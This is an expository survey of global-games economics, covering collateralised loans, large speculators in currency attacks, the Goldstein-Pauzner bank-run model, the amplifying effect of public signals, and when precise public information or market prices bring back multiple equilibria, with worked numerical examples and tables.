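Morris and Shin use nearly the same game to price a risky loan. Each of many lenders can leave her money in a project, which repays 1 if it survives, or take it out and keep collateral worth κ. The project fails if too many lenders leave, and better collateral makes leaving more attractive. In their numerical example, the project survives if the share of lenders leaving is no more than θ/10, and θ follows a standard normal distribution. Before anyone has a signal, a loan without collateral is worth 0.50. With collateral of 0.2, it is worth only about 0.22, because the project now fails unless θ is above 2. The loan isn't worth 0.50 again until the collateral reaches 0.5. Collateral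 protects each lender if the project fails, but it can leave all of them worse off by making failure more likely.

### A large trader

During the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, and the financier George Soros argued publicly about whether large speculators cause such crises. Corsetti and his co-authors add a large speculator to the regime-change game. This speculator controls a share λ of all the money that can attack the peg, and many small traders control the rest. The speculator also has a private signal, which may be better or worse than theirs.

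When all signals are precise but the large trader's is far more precise than the others, the threshold rises from 1 − c to 1 − c + λc. Just below the threshold, he attacks for certain, which adds λ to the size of the attack. A share 1 − c of the small traders also attack, as before, which adds (1 − λ)(1 − c). The sum is the new threshold. If c = 0.3 and he holds a fifth of the money, the threshold is 0.76 instead of 0.70. The small traders cause part of this increase, because they attack in stronger states when they know he is in the market.

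A large trader whose signal is far worse than the small traders' doesn't change the threshold if his size, λ, is no greater than c. Near the threshold he attacks with probability 1 − c, which is also the share of the small traders he replaces who would have attacked. The small traders can't count on him to attack, so they don't become bolder. If λ is greater than c, he raises the threshold even with poor information.

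This assumes that everyone moves at the same time. If traders can choose when to act and can see what others have done, the small traders prefer to wait, since they lose nothing by waiting and may learn something. The large trader prefers to go first, since the others may follow.

| Threshold when c = 0.3 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No large trader | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Hidden move, much better informed | 0.76 | 0.85 |
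| Hidden move, much worse informed | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Visible move, much worse informed | 0.76 if he attacks, 0.56 if not | 0.85 if he attacks, 0.35 if not |
| Visible move, much better informed | 1 if he attacks, 0 if not | 1 if he attacks, 0 if not |

In the last row, the small traders ignore their own signals and copy the large trader. He attacks whenever the peg can be broken, and they all join in. His size then stops mattering, because his influence comes from what his move reveals. This complicates the case for making hedge funds disclose their positions, which regulators were urging after the turmoil of 1998. Other traders can coordinate around a position they can see. But Corsetti and colleagues note that a fund with large debts may avoid building a large position if it has to disclose it, and their model leaves this out.

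The results are less clear-cut when the errors are large, because in some states a crowd of small traders would have broken the peg, but a large trader who happens to receive a good signal saves it by staying out. More fundamentally, the analysis assumes that the large trader profits from a devaluation. An American pension fund with shares in the country would lose from one, though it might still sell if it thought an attack likely enough. The authors expect a large investor of this kind to make attacks rarer.

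### Why banks make themselves vulnerable

In the simple bank game, a 10 per cent charge on early withdrawals lowers the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.39, which makes runs less likely. But the game treats the deposit terms as fixed, when in fact banks choose them.

Diamond and Dybvig explained why a bank would offer terms that expose it to runs. People don't know when they will need their savings, and a bank can insure them against needing the money early. In *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, Goldstein and Pauzner (2005) add risky investments and private signals to this model so they can calculate how often runs occur.

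Each person starts with one unit of money. A fraction q turn out to be impatient and must spend early, while the rest are patient and can wait. An investment returns 1 if its owner liquidates it early. If she waits, it returns R with probability p(θ), which rises with the state θ, and otherwise nothing. Someone who invests without a bank and needs the money early therefore gets 1. A bank can promise early withdrawers a payment r above 1, leaving less for those who wait. If people are sufficiently risk-averse, they all prefer this arrangement before they learn their type.

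For example, suppose each depositor puts in 1, a fifth of them are impatient (q = 0.2), a successful investment returns four times the amount invested (R = 4), and the bank promises 1.1 to anyone who withdraws early (r = 1.1). If only the impatient withdraw, the bank liquidates 0.22 of its investment per depositor to pay them. The other 0.78 grows to 3.12 if the investment succeeds, which gives each patient depositor 3.9. But if everyone withdraws, the bank runs out of money after paying 91 per cent of them, so a patient depositor who expects everyone else to withdraw should withdraw too.

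Her decision depends on the share n of all depositors who withdraw early. While n is below 1/r, the bank can pay everyone who asks, so withdrawing gives her r for certain. Waiting gives her R(1 − rn)/(1 − n) if the investment succeeds. Once n passes 1/r, waiting gives her nothing, and withdrawing gives her r with probability 1/(rn), the chance that she reaches the counter in time. A patient depositor at the cutoff thinks n equally likely to be anything between q and 1, because the impatient always withdraw. If u measures the satisfaction she gets from an amount of money, with u(0) = 0, and the errors are very small, she is indifferent when

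p(θ*) × ∫ u(R(1 − rn)/(1 − n)) dn = u(r)(1 − qr + ln r)/r,

where the integral runs from q to 1/r. The left side is what she expects from waiting and the right side is what she expects from withdrawing. The logarithm comes from the cases in which the bank runs dry.

### Panic and insolvency

In some states, the bank's investment is so likely to fail that a patient depositor would withdraw even if she knew all the other patient depositors were staying. Runs in those states don't depend on panic. Between that range and θ*, she would stay if the others stayed, and she withdraws only because she expects them to withdraw. Goldstein and Pauzner call a run in this second range panic-based.

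The table continues the example, where u(c) = c/(c + 0.5) measures satisfaction. It gives both limits in terms of the investment's chance of success.

| Early payment r | Insolvency alone causes a run below | Patient depositors run below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 75% | 75% |
| 1.05 | 76% | 83% |
| 1.10 | 78% | 91% |
| 1.15 | 79% | 99% |

If a bank pays 1.10 to depositors who withdraw early and its investment has an 85 per cent chance of success, it fails because depositors panic. If the chance were 95 per cent, patient depositors would leave their money in. The state of the economy therefore determines whether depositors panic, because it determines what they expect of each other, although it doesn't force anyone to run.

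Economists had long disagreed about whether bank runs follow bad news or come from self-fulfilling fear. In this model, a panic run does both, which makes it hard to distinguish in practice from a run caused by bad news alone. Even if banks fail mostly in bad times, their depositors may have left only because they feared others would.

### The price of generous terms

An early payment r of exactly 1 provides no insurance and leads to no panics. Raising r makes withdrawing more attractive and waiting less attractive, because less is left in the bank. Each depositor also knows that the others face the same temptation, which gives her another reason to withdraw. A higher r also makes withdrawing riskier, because fewer people get any money in a run, but Goldstein and Pauzner prove that this effect is always the weaker one when the errors are small. In the table, raising r from 1.00 to 1.10 raises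 the insolvency limit by three percentage points and the point at which depositors run by sixteen.

Even so, the best early payment is above 1, provided that the range of states in which the investment should be liquidated anyway is not too large. A small increase from 1 brings a substantial gain because it moves money to people who value it much more. The extra runs it causes do little harm because they happen in states where the investment is worth barely more than its liquidation value. But the increase also leaves a few depositors with nothing in runs that would have happened anyway, which is why the range of states where those runs happen can't be too large.

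But the best payment is lower than Diamond and Dybvig's, because they chose r as if runs would not happen. Suppose the investment in the example succeeds 95 per cent of the time on average. A planner who could see which people were impatient would pay them about 1.53 each. But if a bank promised more than about 1.16, its patient depositors would run in almost every state, so it has to offer less insurance than its customers would like.

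A bank might try to avoid this by paying less as the queue grows longer. Other economists have studied such contracts, but Goldstein and Pauzner note that real banks don't offer them. They suggest that a bank with this freedom could lie about the length of the queue to pay less, whereas an ordinary bank must pay the fixed amount or fail.

Elamin raises a different objection in *On the Non-Optimality of a Diamond-Dybvig Contract in the Goldstein-Pauzner Environment*. Goldstein and Pauzner look for the best r within the type of contract Diamond and Dybvig proposed. But when the investment can fail, patient depositors also want insurance against failure, which this type of contract doesn't provide. Elamin finds that this type is best only if the first small amount of money is not too valuable to someone who has nothing. In general, the best contract may not expose the bank to runs at all. The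 model is therefore more convincing about how standard deposits lead to panics than about why banks should offer such deposits.

### Where complementarity stops

The bank model lacks the full strategic complementarity that the elimination argument relied on. A patient depositor's incentive to run grows as more people withdraw, but only until the bank has just enough to pay them. Beyond that point, waiting gets her nothing, and each additional withdrawal lowers her chance of being paid if she runs. With r at 1.10, running is worth 0.69 more to her than waiting when 91 per cent of depositors withdraw, but only about 0.63 more when all of them do.

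Goldstein and Pauzner's proof therefore relies on the weaker property that more withdrawals make waiting less attractive whenever waiting is the better choice. This means the advantage of waiting changes sign only once as withdrawals increase. They show that this is enough to produce a single threshold, and that no other kind of equilibrium exists.

With this weaker property, the proof needs uniformly distributed errors. Morris and Shin can allow a wider class of errors if they consider only threshold strategies, but they don't know whether other equilibria are then possible. Jean-Charles Rochet and Xavier Vives avoided the problem by having fund managers decide for the depositors and giving the managers incentives that restore full complementarity.

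Goldstein and Pauzner also need states so good that no patient depositor would run. They assume that in the best states, liquidating the investment early also returns R, so the bank can always pay. Alternatively, a rich outsider might buy a bank she knew to be sound. This is plausible for one bank, but less so if the bank represents the whole world economy, which leaves no outsider to buy it. Without such states, the model again has multiple equilibria, although several standard criteria for choosing among them select the same threshold.

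### Using the threshold for policy

Because the threshold depends on the contract, anything that changes the contract also changes how often runs occur. Deposit insurance, for example, calms depositors, but an insured bank no longer bears the full cost of a run, so it sets the early payment too high. Goldstein and Pauzner point out that runs can then be more frequent than is best for society. A bank that suspends withdrawals may turn away people who really need their money. Because the model gives a probability for runs, it can be used to weigh these drawbacks against the benefits, but Goldstein and Pauzner left that calculation to later work.

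*Optimal Bank Regulation in the Presence of Credit and Run Risk* studies regulation with a new version of their game. Depositors receive signals about how much the bank's loans would fetch if it called them in early, rather than about the loans' chance of success in the long run. They withdraw if the signal falls below a cutoff, which depends on the bank's balance sheet and profitability as well as the deposit contract.

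## Why does a public signal move people more than its information does?

So far, people in the models have had only private signals. When they also see a public signal y, each person learns about the state, θ, and about what everyone else has learned. Someone who only had to estimate θ would weight the two signals by their precision, but someone who also wants to act as others do gives y more weight than that. Morris and Shin worked out how much more in two games.

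### Guessing the state and guessing each other

John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper competition. In Levin's retelling, the paper printed photographs of young women, and readers won by picking the one most other readers would vote for. A reader's own view of the faces mattered only as a clue to what other readers thought.

In the beauty-contest game that Morris and Shin based on this story, each member of a large crowd chooses a number, a. She loses more the further a is from the state, and more the further it is from other people's numbers. The weight on matching others is r, a number between 0 and 1. (It has nothing to do with the early payment r in the bank model.) Because her losses grow with the square of each distance, her best choice is a weighted average:

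a = (1 − r) × (her estimate of θ) + r × (her estimate of the average action).

The formula above also gives the market-clearing price in an older model by Edmund Phelps and Robert Lucas, in which producers live on separate islands. Supply on an island depends on how its price compares with the average price elsewhere, and demand depends on how that price compares with the money supply, θ. In this model, r is larger when supply is more responsive than demand.

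To find the equilibrium, suppose everybody else puts a weight w on the private signal and 1 − w on the public one. In a large crowd the private errors cancel out, so the average action is wθ + (1 − w)y. She already knows y, so she only has to estimate θ, and her estimate is E = (αy + βx)/(α + β). Her best choice is therefore

a = (1 − r)E + r(wE + (1 − w)y).

Her private signal enters only through E, so its weight in her action is (1 − r + rw)β/(α + β). In equilibrium she weights her signal as the others weight theirs, so this must equal w. Solving for w and substituting gives

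a = (αy + β(1 − r)x) / (α + β(1 − r)).

This is the formula for estimating θ with β(1 − r) in place of β, so a person acts as if her private signal were less precise than she knows it to be. If α = β = 1, the public signal has a weight of 0.50 in her estimate of θ, but its weight in her action is 0.67 when r is 0.5 and 0.83 when r is 0.8. The person who earlier combined a published figure of 0.4 with her own reading of 0.7 estimated θ at 0.64. Her best action is 0.60 when r is 0.5 and about 0.53 when r is 0.8.

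She would give y extra weight even if nobody else did. Suppose r is 0.5 and the others simply report their estimates, giving each signal a weight of one half. Their average action then depends directly on y, and her best reply is to give y a weight of 0.625. If everyone does that, the average action follows y more closely, and the best reply rises to about 0.66, and then towards 0.67. In this example, most of the extra weight comes from the first step, and the rest comes from each person allowing for the others' extra weight. Morris and Shin call the result an overreaction, although nobody in the model is making a mistake.

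### Beliefs about beliefs

The extra weight comes from higher-order beliefs. Take α = β = 1 again, and suppose the public signal y is 0 and a person's own signal is 1. She estimates θ at 0.5. She knows that the others' estimates average (y + θ)/2, so she expects their average estimate to be 0.25. She also expects that the others, on average, expect the average estimate to be 0.125.

| Belief | Value when y = 0 and x = 1 | Weight on y |
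|---|---|---|
| Her estimate of θ | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Her estimate of the average estimate | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Her estimate of what others, on average, take the average estimate to be | 0.125 | 0.875 |

At level k of the hierarchy, the weight on the public signal y is 1 − (β/(α + β))^k, which approaches 1 as k rises. At each further level, a player has to guess at private signals she hasn't seen, and her guess relies partly on y. She never has to guess at y itself, because everybody has it.

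Her action combines all these levels because it depends on her estimate of the average action, which depends on what others expect the average action to be, and so on. Repeatedly substituting the rule for the best choice into itself gives the first level a weight of 1 − r, the second (1 − r)r, the third (1 − r)r², and so on. With r at 0.5, the weight on y is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.125 × 0.875 + ..., for a total of about 0.67. A larger r moves weight to the higher levels, where expectations depend mostly on y.

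A single person's beliefs don't drift in this way. Her best forecast of her own forecast tomorrow is her forecast today, since otherwise she would change it now. This is the law of iterated expectations, and it fails for the average forecast of a crowd whose members know different things. If it held for the crowd, the weights in the table would all be 0.50, and y would get only the weight its accuracy justifies. The drift doesn't depend on bell-shaped errors. Morris and Shin cite Dov Samet's result that higher-order expectations generally converge to what people would expect from the public information alone. Michael Woodford has used the slow movement of these higher-order beliefs to explain why many economic series are so persistent.

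Publicity adds weight to a signal only where people want to match each other, and under strategic substitutes it reduces that weight. Suppose each person wants an action close to θ minus the average action, as a firm might produce less when it expects its rivals to produce more. With equally precise signals, the public one then gets a third of the total weight instead of half, because people rely more on their private signals to avoid doing what everybody else does. Roy Radner found the same pattern in 1962 for a team of two whose joint loss rises with the product of their errors.

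### Partly public signals

Real announcements are rarely as public as y, because some people misread them and others hear a garbled version. Myatt and Wallace (2008), in *On the Sources and Value of Information*, argue that no information is truly public or private in the sense these models assume. In their model, people have many signals, each partly public and partly private, and a signal's influence on behaviour depends on how public it is relative to the others.

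A small change to the beauty-contest game shows that readers give a report more weight when they share more of its error, even if its accuracy stays the same. Suppose a report has a total precision of 1, with half the variance of its error coming from the publisher's mistake, which all readers share, and half from each reader's own misreading. Each reader also has an ordinary private signal of precision 1. With r at 0.5, readers give the report a weight of 0.57. They would give it 0.67 if the whole error were shared and 0.50 if none of it were.

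The same reasoning applies to signals that look private. Analysts who work separately but from the same raw data share part of their error, so each can infer something about the others' errors from her own estimate. Morris and Shin found effects similar to those in the basic model when they allowed for such correlated errors.

### The investment game with a public signal

In the beauty-contest game, people can respond to a signal by a little or a lot. But a depositor or trader usually has to choose between two actions, so the public signal affects her by changing how good the state must look before she acts. Morris and Shin calculate this effect for the crowd version of the investment game, where investing pays θ minus the share of others who stay out.

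Each person combines y and x into an estimate of θ, and invests if the estimate is above a cutoff κ. Someone with public signal y reaches an estimate of κ when her private signal is

x = κ + (α/β)(κ − y).

Now take a person whose estimate is exactly κ. She expects other people's private signals to centre on κ, with a variance that adds her uncertainty about θ to their errors:

1/(α + β) + 1/β = (α + 2β)/(β(α + β)).

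The others stay out if their private signals fall short of the required x, which is (α/β)(κ − y) above the centre. Dividing this distance by the standard deviation gives the share she expects to stay out, Φ(√γ(κ − y)), where

γ = (α²/β) × (α + β)/(α + 2β).

She breaks even when her estimate of θ equals that share, so the cutoff solves

κ = Φ(√γ(κ − y)).

If y is 0.5, the solution is 0.5, the same as without a public signal. If y is lower, the person at the cutoff no longer thinks she is equally likely to hold any rank in the crowd. Her estimate is above y only because her private signal was unusually good, so she expects most of the others to be more pessimistic.

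With α = β = 1, γ is 2/3. Suppose y falls from 0.5 to 0 and everybody keeps the old cutoff of 0.50. A person whose estimate of θ is 0.50 would expect 66 per cent of the others to stay out, so she would lose by investing. If everybody raised the cutoff to 0.66, a person with that estimate would expect 70 per cent to stay out, so she would lose too. The cutoff and the expected share are equal at about 0.72. A person at that cutoff has a private signal of about 1.44. She estimates θ at 0.72 but expects the others' estimates to average only 0.36.

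If the true value of θ is 0.5, half the people invest when y is 0.5, but only 17 per cent do when y is 0. If the bad news had lowered their estimates of θ but left the cutoff at 0.50, 31 per cent would have invested. Good news has a symmetric effect, so a y of 1 lowers the cutoff to about 0.28.

### The publicity multiplier

Morris and Shin measure the strategic part of this effect by calculating how much a person's private signal must rise to offset a small fall, d, in the public signal y. An increase of (α/β)d keeps her estimate of θ unchanged. Keeping her indifferent about investing takes a larger increase, because the cutoff rises too. The publicity multiplier is the larger increase divided by the smaller one.

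The cutoff rises because the person on the margin expects more people to stay out. Let m be the rate at which that expected share grows as the gap between κ and y widens:

m = √γ × φ(√γ(κ − y)),

where φ is the height of the bell curve, which is at most about 0.40. The fall in y widens the gap by d, which raises the cutoff by md. This widens the gap again and raises the cutoff by a further m²d, and so on. The total rise is d × m/(1 − m). Substituting it into the equation for the required private signal gives

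publicity multiplier = (1 + (β/α)m) / (1 − m).

With α = β = 1 and y = 0.5, m is 0.326 and the multiplier is about 1.97. The public signal thus has nearly twice the effect that its information would justify. (In the beauty-contest game the same measure equals 1/(1 − r), so it is exactly 2 when r is 0.5.)

The multiplier falls to about 1.75 when y is 0 and 1.20 when y is −1. When y is −1, the cutoff is already 0.94 and the person on the margin expects almost nobody else to invest, so worse news can hardly discourage her further. The cutoff also can't exceed 1, because above that point investing is the dominant choice. Publicity therefore matters most when the public signal doesn't clearly favor either investing or staying out.

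Morris and Shin suggest applying the idea to corporate debt and run-down neighbourhoods. The standard way of pricing corporate debt, which goes back to Robert Merton, underestimates the return that lenders demand, especially for the riskiest bonds. Morris and Shin argue that bad public news about a weak borrower makes each lender more pessimistic about the other lenders as well as about the borrower. They also think publicity could help a run-down neighbourhood, where a firm's return depends on whether other firms move in. A well-advertised project such as a football stadium might attract more investment than its direct contribution would explain. Both applications are plausible, but neither by itself separates the multiplier from other explanations. For example, lenders may demand a higher return on a risky bond simply because it is hard to sell.

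### Very precise private signals

A March 2001 draft of Morris and Shin's survey states that the multiplier is very small when private signals are very precise, but the draft's formula implies the opposite. The table keeps α at 1 and lowers y from 0.5 to 0. Its middle columns show how much higher the private signal of a person on the margin must then be.

| Private precision β | Rise needed to keep the same estimate | Rise needed to keep investing | Multiplier at y = 0.5 |
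|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.0015 | 29 |

Both middle columns shrink towards zero, so the public signal does lose its absolute effect. But its information loses value faster than its strategic role does, and the ratio between them grows without limit, roughly with the square root of β. (In the first row the two rises differ by a factor of 1.89 instead of 1.97, because the multiplier describes small changes around y = 0.5.)

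The slip is understandable. Gilli (2022) observes in *Notes on Global Games* that the multiplier increases with γ, and γ does go to zero as private signals become exact. But his observation holds for a fixed ratio of β to α. When β rises alone, that ratio also rises, which more than offsets the fall in γ.

The multiplier is also large when private signals are very imprecise. With α still at 1, it is about 1.84 when β is between 2 and 3, and rises to 6.7 when β falls to 0.2. It grows in this range because m approaches 1, so each rise in the cutoff causes another almost as large. If private signals become even less precise, the equation for κ can have several solutions, and the multiplier is no longer well defined.

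*Multiplier effect and comparative statics in global games of regime change* (Szkup, 2020) generalizes the first result. Szkup splits the effect of any change on the threshold θ* into two factors. The direct effect is how much θ* would move if people still believed that the regime falls at the old threshold. The multiplier effect reflects how those beliefs adjust. It is always greater than 1, is the same whichever part of the game changes, and includes the publicity multiplier as a special case. As private signals become exact, it goes to infinity while the direct effect goes to zero.

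In the regime-change game with a cost of attacking c and a threshold of 1 − c, raising c from 0.30 to 0.31 lowers the threshold by 0.01, whatever the size of the private errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the direct effect is only about 0.0022, and changes in beliefs multiply it by 4.5. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the direct effect is about 0.0003 and the multiplier is about 36. A crowd therefore amplifies a tax change that everybody knows about, just as it amplifies an announcement.

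### A public signal with almost no information

The absolute effect of y disappears in the table because only the private signals become more precise. Morris and Shin also consider a case in which both kinds improve, but the private ones improve much faster, so that β = α²/c for some fixed number c (here just a constant, not the cost of attacking). The weight of y in anyone's estimate of θ then goes to zero. But γ approaches c/2, and so the cutoff still depends on y:

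κ = Φ(√(c/2) × (κ − y)).

The example in the March 2001 draft sets c = 1 and y = 1/3. The draft gives the cutoff as 0.7, but solving the equation gives about 0.57. (A cutoff of 0.7 would fit c = 4.) The public signal therefore raises the cutoff from 0.50 to about 0.57, a smaller effect than the draft reports.

A public signal can change the outcome completely even when it gets little weight in each person's estimate. Suppose the public signal y has precision α = 100 and each private signal has precision β = 10,000, so that y gets only 1 per cent of the weight. If θ is 0.53 and there is no public signal, more than 99 per cent of people invest. With an unluckily low public signal of 1/3, a person needs a private signal of nearly 0.57 to invest, and almost nobody has one. The information in the public signal would by itself raise that requirement by less than 0.002, but the actual increase is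 about forty times as large.

Each person in this example mostly ignores the report when she estimates θ. But someone on the margin of investing has a private signal well above y, so she suspects that the others have signals slightly lower than hers. Because private errors are so small, that slight difference is enough to put most of them below the cutoff.

### Repeating what people already know

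Financial markets sometimes react strongly when a central banker states the obvious or reaffirms a familiar policy. Morris and Shin think this can be rational, because traders learn from a public statement what other traders have heard. Similarly, they write that a conference call in which a major market participant briefs hundreds of people at once moves the market more than separate briefings with the same content.

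The argument depends on a difference between what people know and what they think others know. Suppose that everyone in the investment game has privately read a report that puts θ at 0, and each person wrongly believes she is the only one who has. With α = β = 1, she lowers her estimate of θ but expects the others to keep using a cutoff of 0.50 on their own signals, so the cutoff for her estimate also stays at 0.50. If someone then reads the report aloud to all of them, nobody's estimate of θ changes, because they have all read it already. But the cutoff rises to 0.72, and if θ is really 0.5, the share who invest drops from 31 to 17 per cent.

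A signal can also be partly public. In the beauty-contest game with r at 0.5 and equally precise signals, a person who thinks she alone has read the report gives it a weight of 0.50. The weight rises to 0.57 if it is common knowledge that half of the others have read it, and to 0.67 if it is common knowledge that they all have. An announcement to everyone therefore changes behaviour less when people already believed that most of the others knew. Advertisers may value a large shared audience for the same reason, as Michael Chwe has argued about the Super Bowl.

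Once the report is common knowledge, reading it aloud a second time has no effect in either game, because it doesn't change anyone's estimate of θ or of other people's estimates. If a game has several equilibria, people could still treat the repetition as a sunspot, but then its content would be irrelevant.

This makes market reactions to familiar statements hard to interpret. Traders who sell after a central banker repeats an old warning may have realised that everyone else has now heard it. They may also have concluded that the central bank is more worried than they thought, since it chose to repeat the warning that day. In that case the warning gave them new information, and they could have reacted just as strongly even if each of them cared only about the state.

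## When does a public signal bring back several possible outcomes?

The investment game has a single cutoff only while public information is weak relative to private information. With a public signal y, the cutoff κ solves

κ = Φ(√γ(κ − y)),

where γ rises with the precision of the public signal, α, and falls with the precision of the private ones, β. When κ rises a little, the right side rises at most √γ/√(2π) times as much, because the bell curve is never higher than 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. If γ is at most 2π (about 6.28), the two sides can meet only once. Morris and Shin show that the strategy with this cutoff is then also the only one that survives iterated elimination. If γ is above 2π, some values of y give three solutions.

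With β = 1, γ reaches 2π when α is about 2.8. Suppose α is 4 and y is 0.5. Cutoffs of 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95 then all solve the equation. A person who estimates θ at 0.05 must have had a very low private signal, so she expects 95 per cent of the others to be more optimistic than she is. If they all use the cutoff of 0.05, she expects 95 per cent of them to invest, and she just breaks even. A person who estimates θ at 0.95 expects 95 per cent of the others to be more pessimistic. If they all use the cutoff of 0.95, she expects only 5 per cent of them to invest, and she also just breaks even. If the true θ is 0.5, about 99 per cent of people invest under the low cutoff and about 1 per cent under the high one.

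Without a public signal, any larger group of investors unravelled, starting with the member who had the lowest signal. A precise public signal prevents this, because that member knows that she is an outlier and that nearly everybody else is safely inside the group. Everyone sees y, relies on it heavily and knows that the others do too, so it is close to common knowledge that θ is near y. If y is well inside the range where both outcomes are possible when θ is common knowledge, both become possible again. Morris and Shin note that with a sufficiently precise public signal, elimination rules out neither action for anyone whose estimate is between 0 and 1, as long as y is also in that range.

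Christian Hellwig studied the same problem in a version of their currency model, which led to his *Public Information, Private Information, and the Multiplicity of Equilibria in Coordination Games* (2002).

### The condition for regime change

Angeletos (2004), in *Morris-Shin and Global Games*, adds a public signal to the regime-change game. The share of people with private signals below the cutoff x* must still be just enough to bring the regime down at θ*:

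Φ(√β(x* − θ*)) = θ*.

But a person at the cutoff now combines her signal with y before comparing her chance of success with the cost, c:

Φ(√(α + β) × (θ* − (αy + βx*)/(α + β))) = c.

Solving the first equation for x* and substituting it into the second gives

θ* = Φ((α/√β)(θ* − y) + √(1 + α/β) × Φ⁻¹(1 − c)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. If α is zero, this is the earlier result, θ* = 1 − c. Otherwise θ* appears on both sides, as κ did, and the right side rises at most (α/√β)/√(2π) times as fast as the left. So there is a single threshold for every y exactly when

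α/√β ≤ √(2π), or about 2.51.

The table shows a case on each side of this line. In both, attacking costs 0.3 and private signals have a standard deviation of 0.1, so β is 100. The ratio α/√β is 1 in the middle column and 5 in the last.

| Public signal y | Regime falls below θ = (α = 10) | Regime falls below θ = (α = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.01, 0.44 or 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

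Bad news raises the threshold gradually under the weaker public signal. The stronger signal produces three thresholds whenever y is between about 0.48 and 0.77. Outside that range, the public signal practically determines the outcome by itself.

A public signal can easily be precise enough to allow several outcomes. An official estimate with a standard deviation of 0.2, twice that of the private signals, has a precision of 25 and a ratio of 2.5, just below the threshold. Because the condition compares α with the square root of β, if the public error is halved, private errors must fall to a quarter of their size to keep the ratio the same.

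Morris and Shin find a similar condition for more general payoffs. If other people's actions affect a person's gain at most K/ε times as much as the state does, a ratio α/√β below √(2π) × ε/K guarantees a single outcome. So the stronger the complementarity, the less public information it takes to bring back several outcomes.

### Markets make their own public signals

These conditions treat α and β as separate quantities, so better private information always helps restore a single threshold. Andrew Atkeson objected in 2001, in a discussion of Morris and Shin's work, that financial markets produce public signals. If prices revealed everything traders knew, the state would become common knowledge again. Before Argentina's crisis of 2001–2002, for example, anyone could follow the steady fall in bank deposits and the forward price of the peso.

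Angeletos and Werning (2006), in *Crises and Prices*, turned the objection into a model in which prices reveal only part of what traders know. People first trade an asset that pays θ, then see its price p and decide whether to attack. A trader with private signal x buys (β/ρ)(x − p) units, where ρ measures her dislike of risk, so she trades more aggressively when her information is better. Private errors cancel out in the crowd, and total demand is (β/ρ)(θ − p). The supply of the asset varies randomly with standard deviation s, and nobody observes it. Setting demand equal to supply gives a price that equals θ plus an error with standard deviation ρs/β. The price is therefore a public signal with precision

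α = β²/(ρs)²,

and the ratio that decides between one outcome and several is

α/√β = β^(3/2)/(ρs)².

This ratio rises with β. Suppose the errors in private signals have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the error in the price has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the ratio is 2.5. If the private errors halve, the error in the price shrinks to a quarter of its size and the ratio rises to 20. If the public signal were instead an official estimate of fixed quality, the ratio would fall to 1.25. As private errors vanish, the Morris and Shin result that slight noise is enough to select one outcome fails, and the model again allows both an equilibrium in which the regime survives at every θ between 0 and 1 and one in which it falls at every such θ.

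Whether a market price brings back several possible outcomes depends on how the market aggregates information, as Angeletos and Werning acknowledge. When private information is very precise, several outcomes return only if the precision of the price grows faster than the square root of β, the precision of private information. If the asset's return is only loosely related to the strength of the regime, the price stays noisy however well informed the traders are, and very precise private information restores a single threshold. Even then, better private information can make it more likely that several outcomes are possible over part of the range of β.

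The asset's return may also depend on the attack, as it does for a bet on the peso. A higher price then discourages attackers, which raises the return, so demand for the asset can rise with its price. The market can therefore clear at several prices. Once people see the price, each has only one best choice, so the several outcomes in this version come entirely from the market.

Hellwig, Mukherji and Tsyvinski (2006) studied a currency crisis in which the market sets the interest rate. In their model, the number of possible outcomes depends on whether the central bank devalues because of large losses of reserves or because of high interest rates. A forecaster would therefore need to know how the central bank decides as well as how good everyone's information is.

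People in a bank run or riot can watch each other, even though there may be no market price to observe. Angeletos and Werning let everyone see a noisy public signal of how many people are attacking, and several outcomes become possible again when either this signal or people's private signals are precise enough. Taken literally, this version of the model has people respond to actions that others are taking at the same moment, which standard game theory doesn't allow. They also report similar results when late movers see what early movers did. Kuhle and Grafenhofer (2019), in *Observing Actions in Bayesian Games*, find that precise private information about others' actions also allows several equilibria, while poor information leaves only one.

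### Surviving an attack

When a regime survives an attack, everyone learns that it was strong enough to survive. Angeletos, Hellwig and Alessandro Pavan built a dynamic version of the regime-change game around this kind of public news in 2007.

In the table's case with α = 10 and y = 0.9, the first attack brings the regime down if θ is below 0.60. If the regime survives, everyone knows that θ is above 0.60 and that the others know it too. Someone who was just willing to attack the first time now sees a smaller chance of success, because the regime's survival has ruled out the states in which she was most likely to win. If nobody learns anything else, nobody attacks again.

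Now suppose that people later receive much better private signals, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Doing nothing is still an equilibrium, since a regime with θ above 0.60 easily survives if nobody attacks. A second attack that succeeds whenever θ is below about 0.69 is also an equilibrium, so the model allows a second attack but doesn't predict one. The second threshold is higher because the optimistic public signal, which had held the first threshold below the 0.70 that private information alone would produce, loses its influence as private signals improve. A regime with θ at 0.65 could therefore survive the first attack and fall to a second, although its strength had not changed.

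### Uniqueness without measuring precision

Outside a model, nobody knows α or β. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, accept that arguments about relative precision have little basis if we can't say what the signals are. They look instead at rank beliefs, meaning how likely a person thinks she is to hold each possible rank in the crowd.

One example is a student who gets a high score on a test and cares only about her rank in the class. If the score mainly suggests that the test was easy, she may think that most of the others did even better. In the investment game, there is a single outcome if a higher signal doesn't change people's beliefs about their rank or makes them think they rank lower. One such case is when people consider every rank equally likely whatever their signal. Then, if investing costs 0.3 and pays 1 when at least 60 per cent invest,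 everyone outside the dominance regions invests, because the cost and the required share add up to less than one.

A precise public signal makes rank beliefs rise with a person's own signal, much as a student who knows how hard a test was can infer that a high score puts her near the top. A person whose private signal is 0.2 above y expects 70 per cent of the others to have lower signals in the table's stronger case, but only 55 per cent in the weaker case. The weaker case still has a single threshold even though rank beliefs rise a little, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

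Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016), in *Common belief foundations of global games*, prove that only one action survives elimination whenever there is approximate common certainty of rank beliefs. They argue that this property drives the earlier selection results. The theory then doesn't depend on a literal story about noisy signals, and one could at least imagine asking people how they think they rank. But Atkeson's objection remains, because people could learn their rank from a price that everybody watches.

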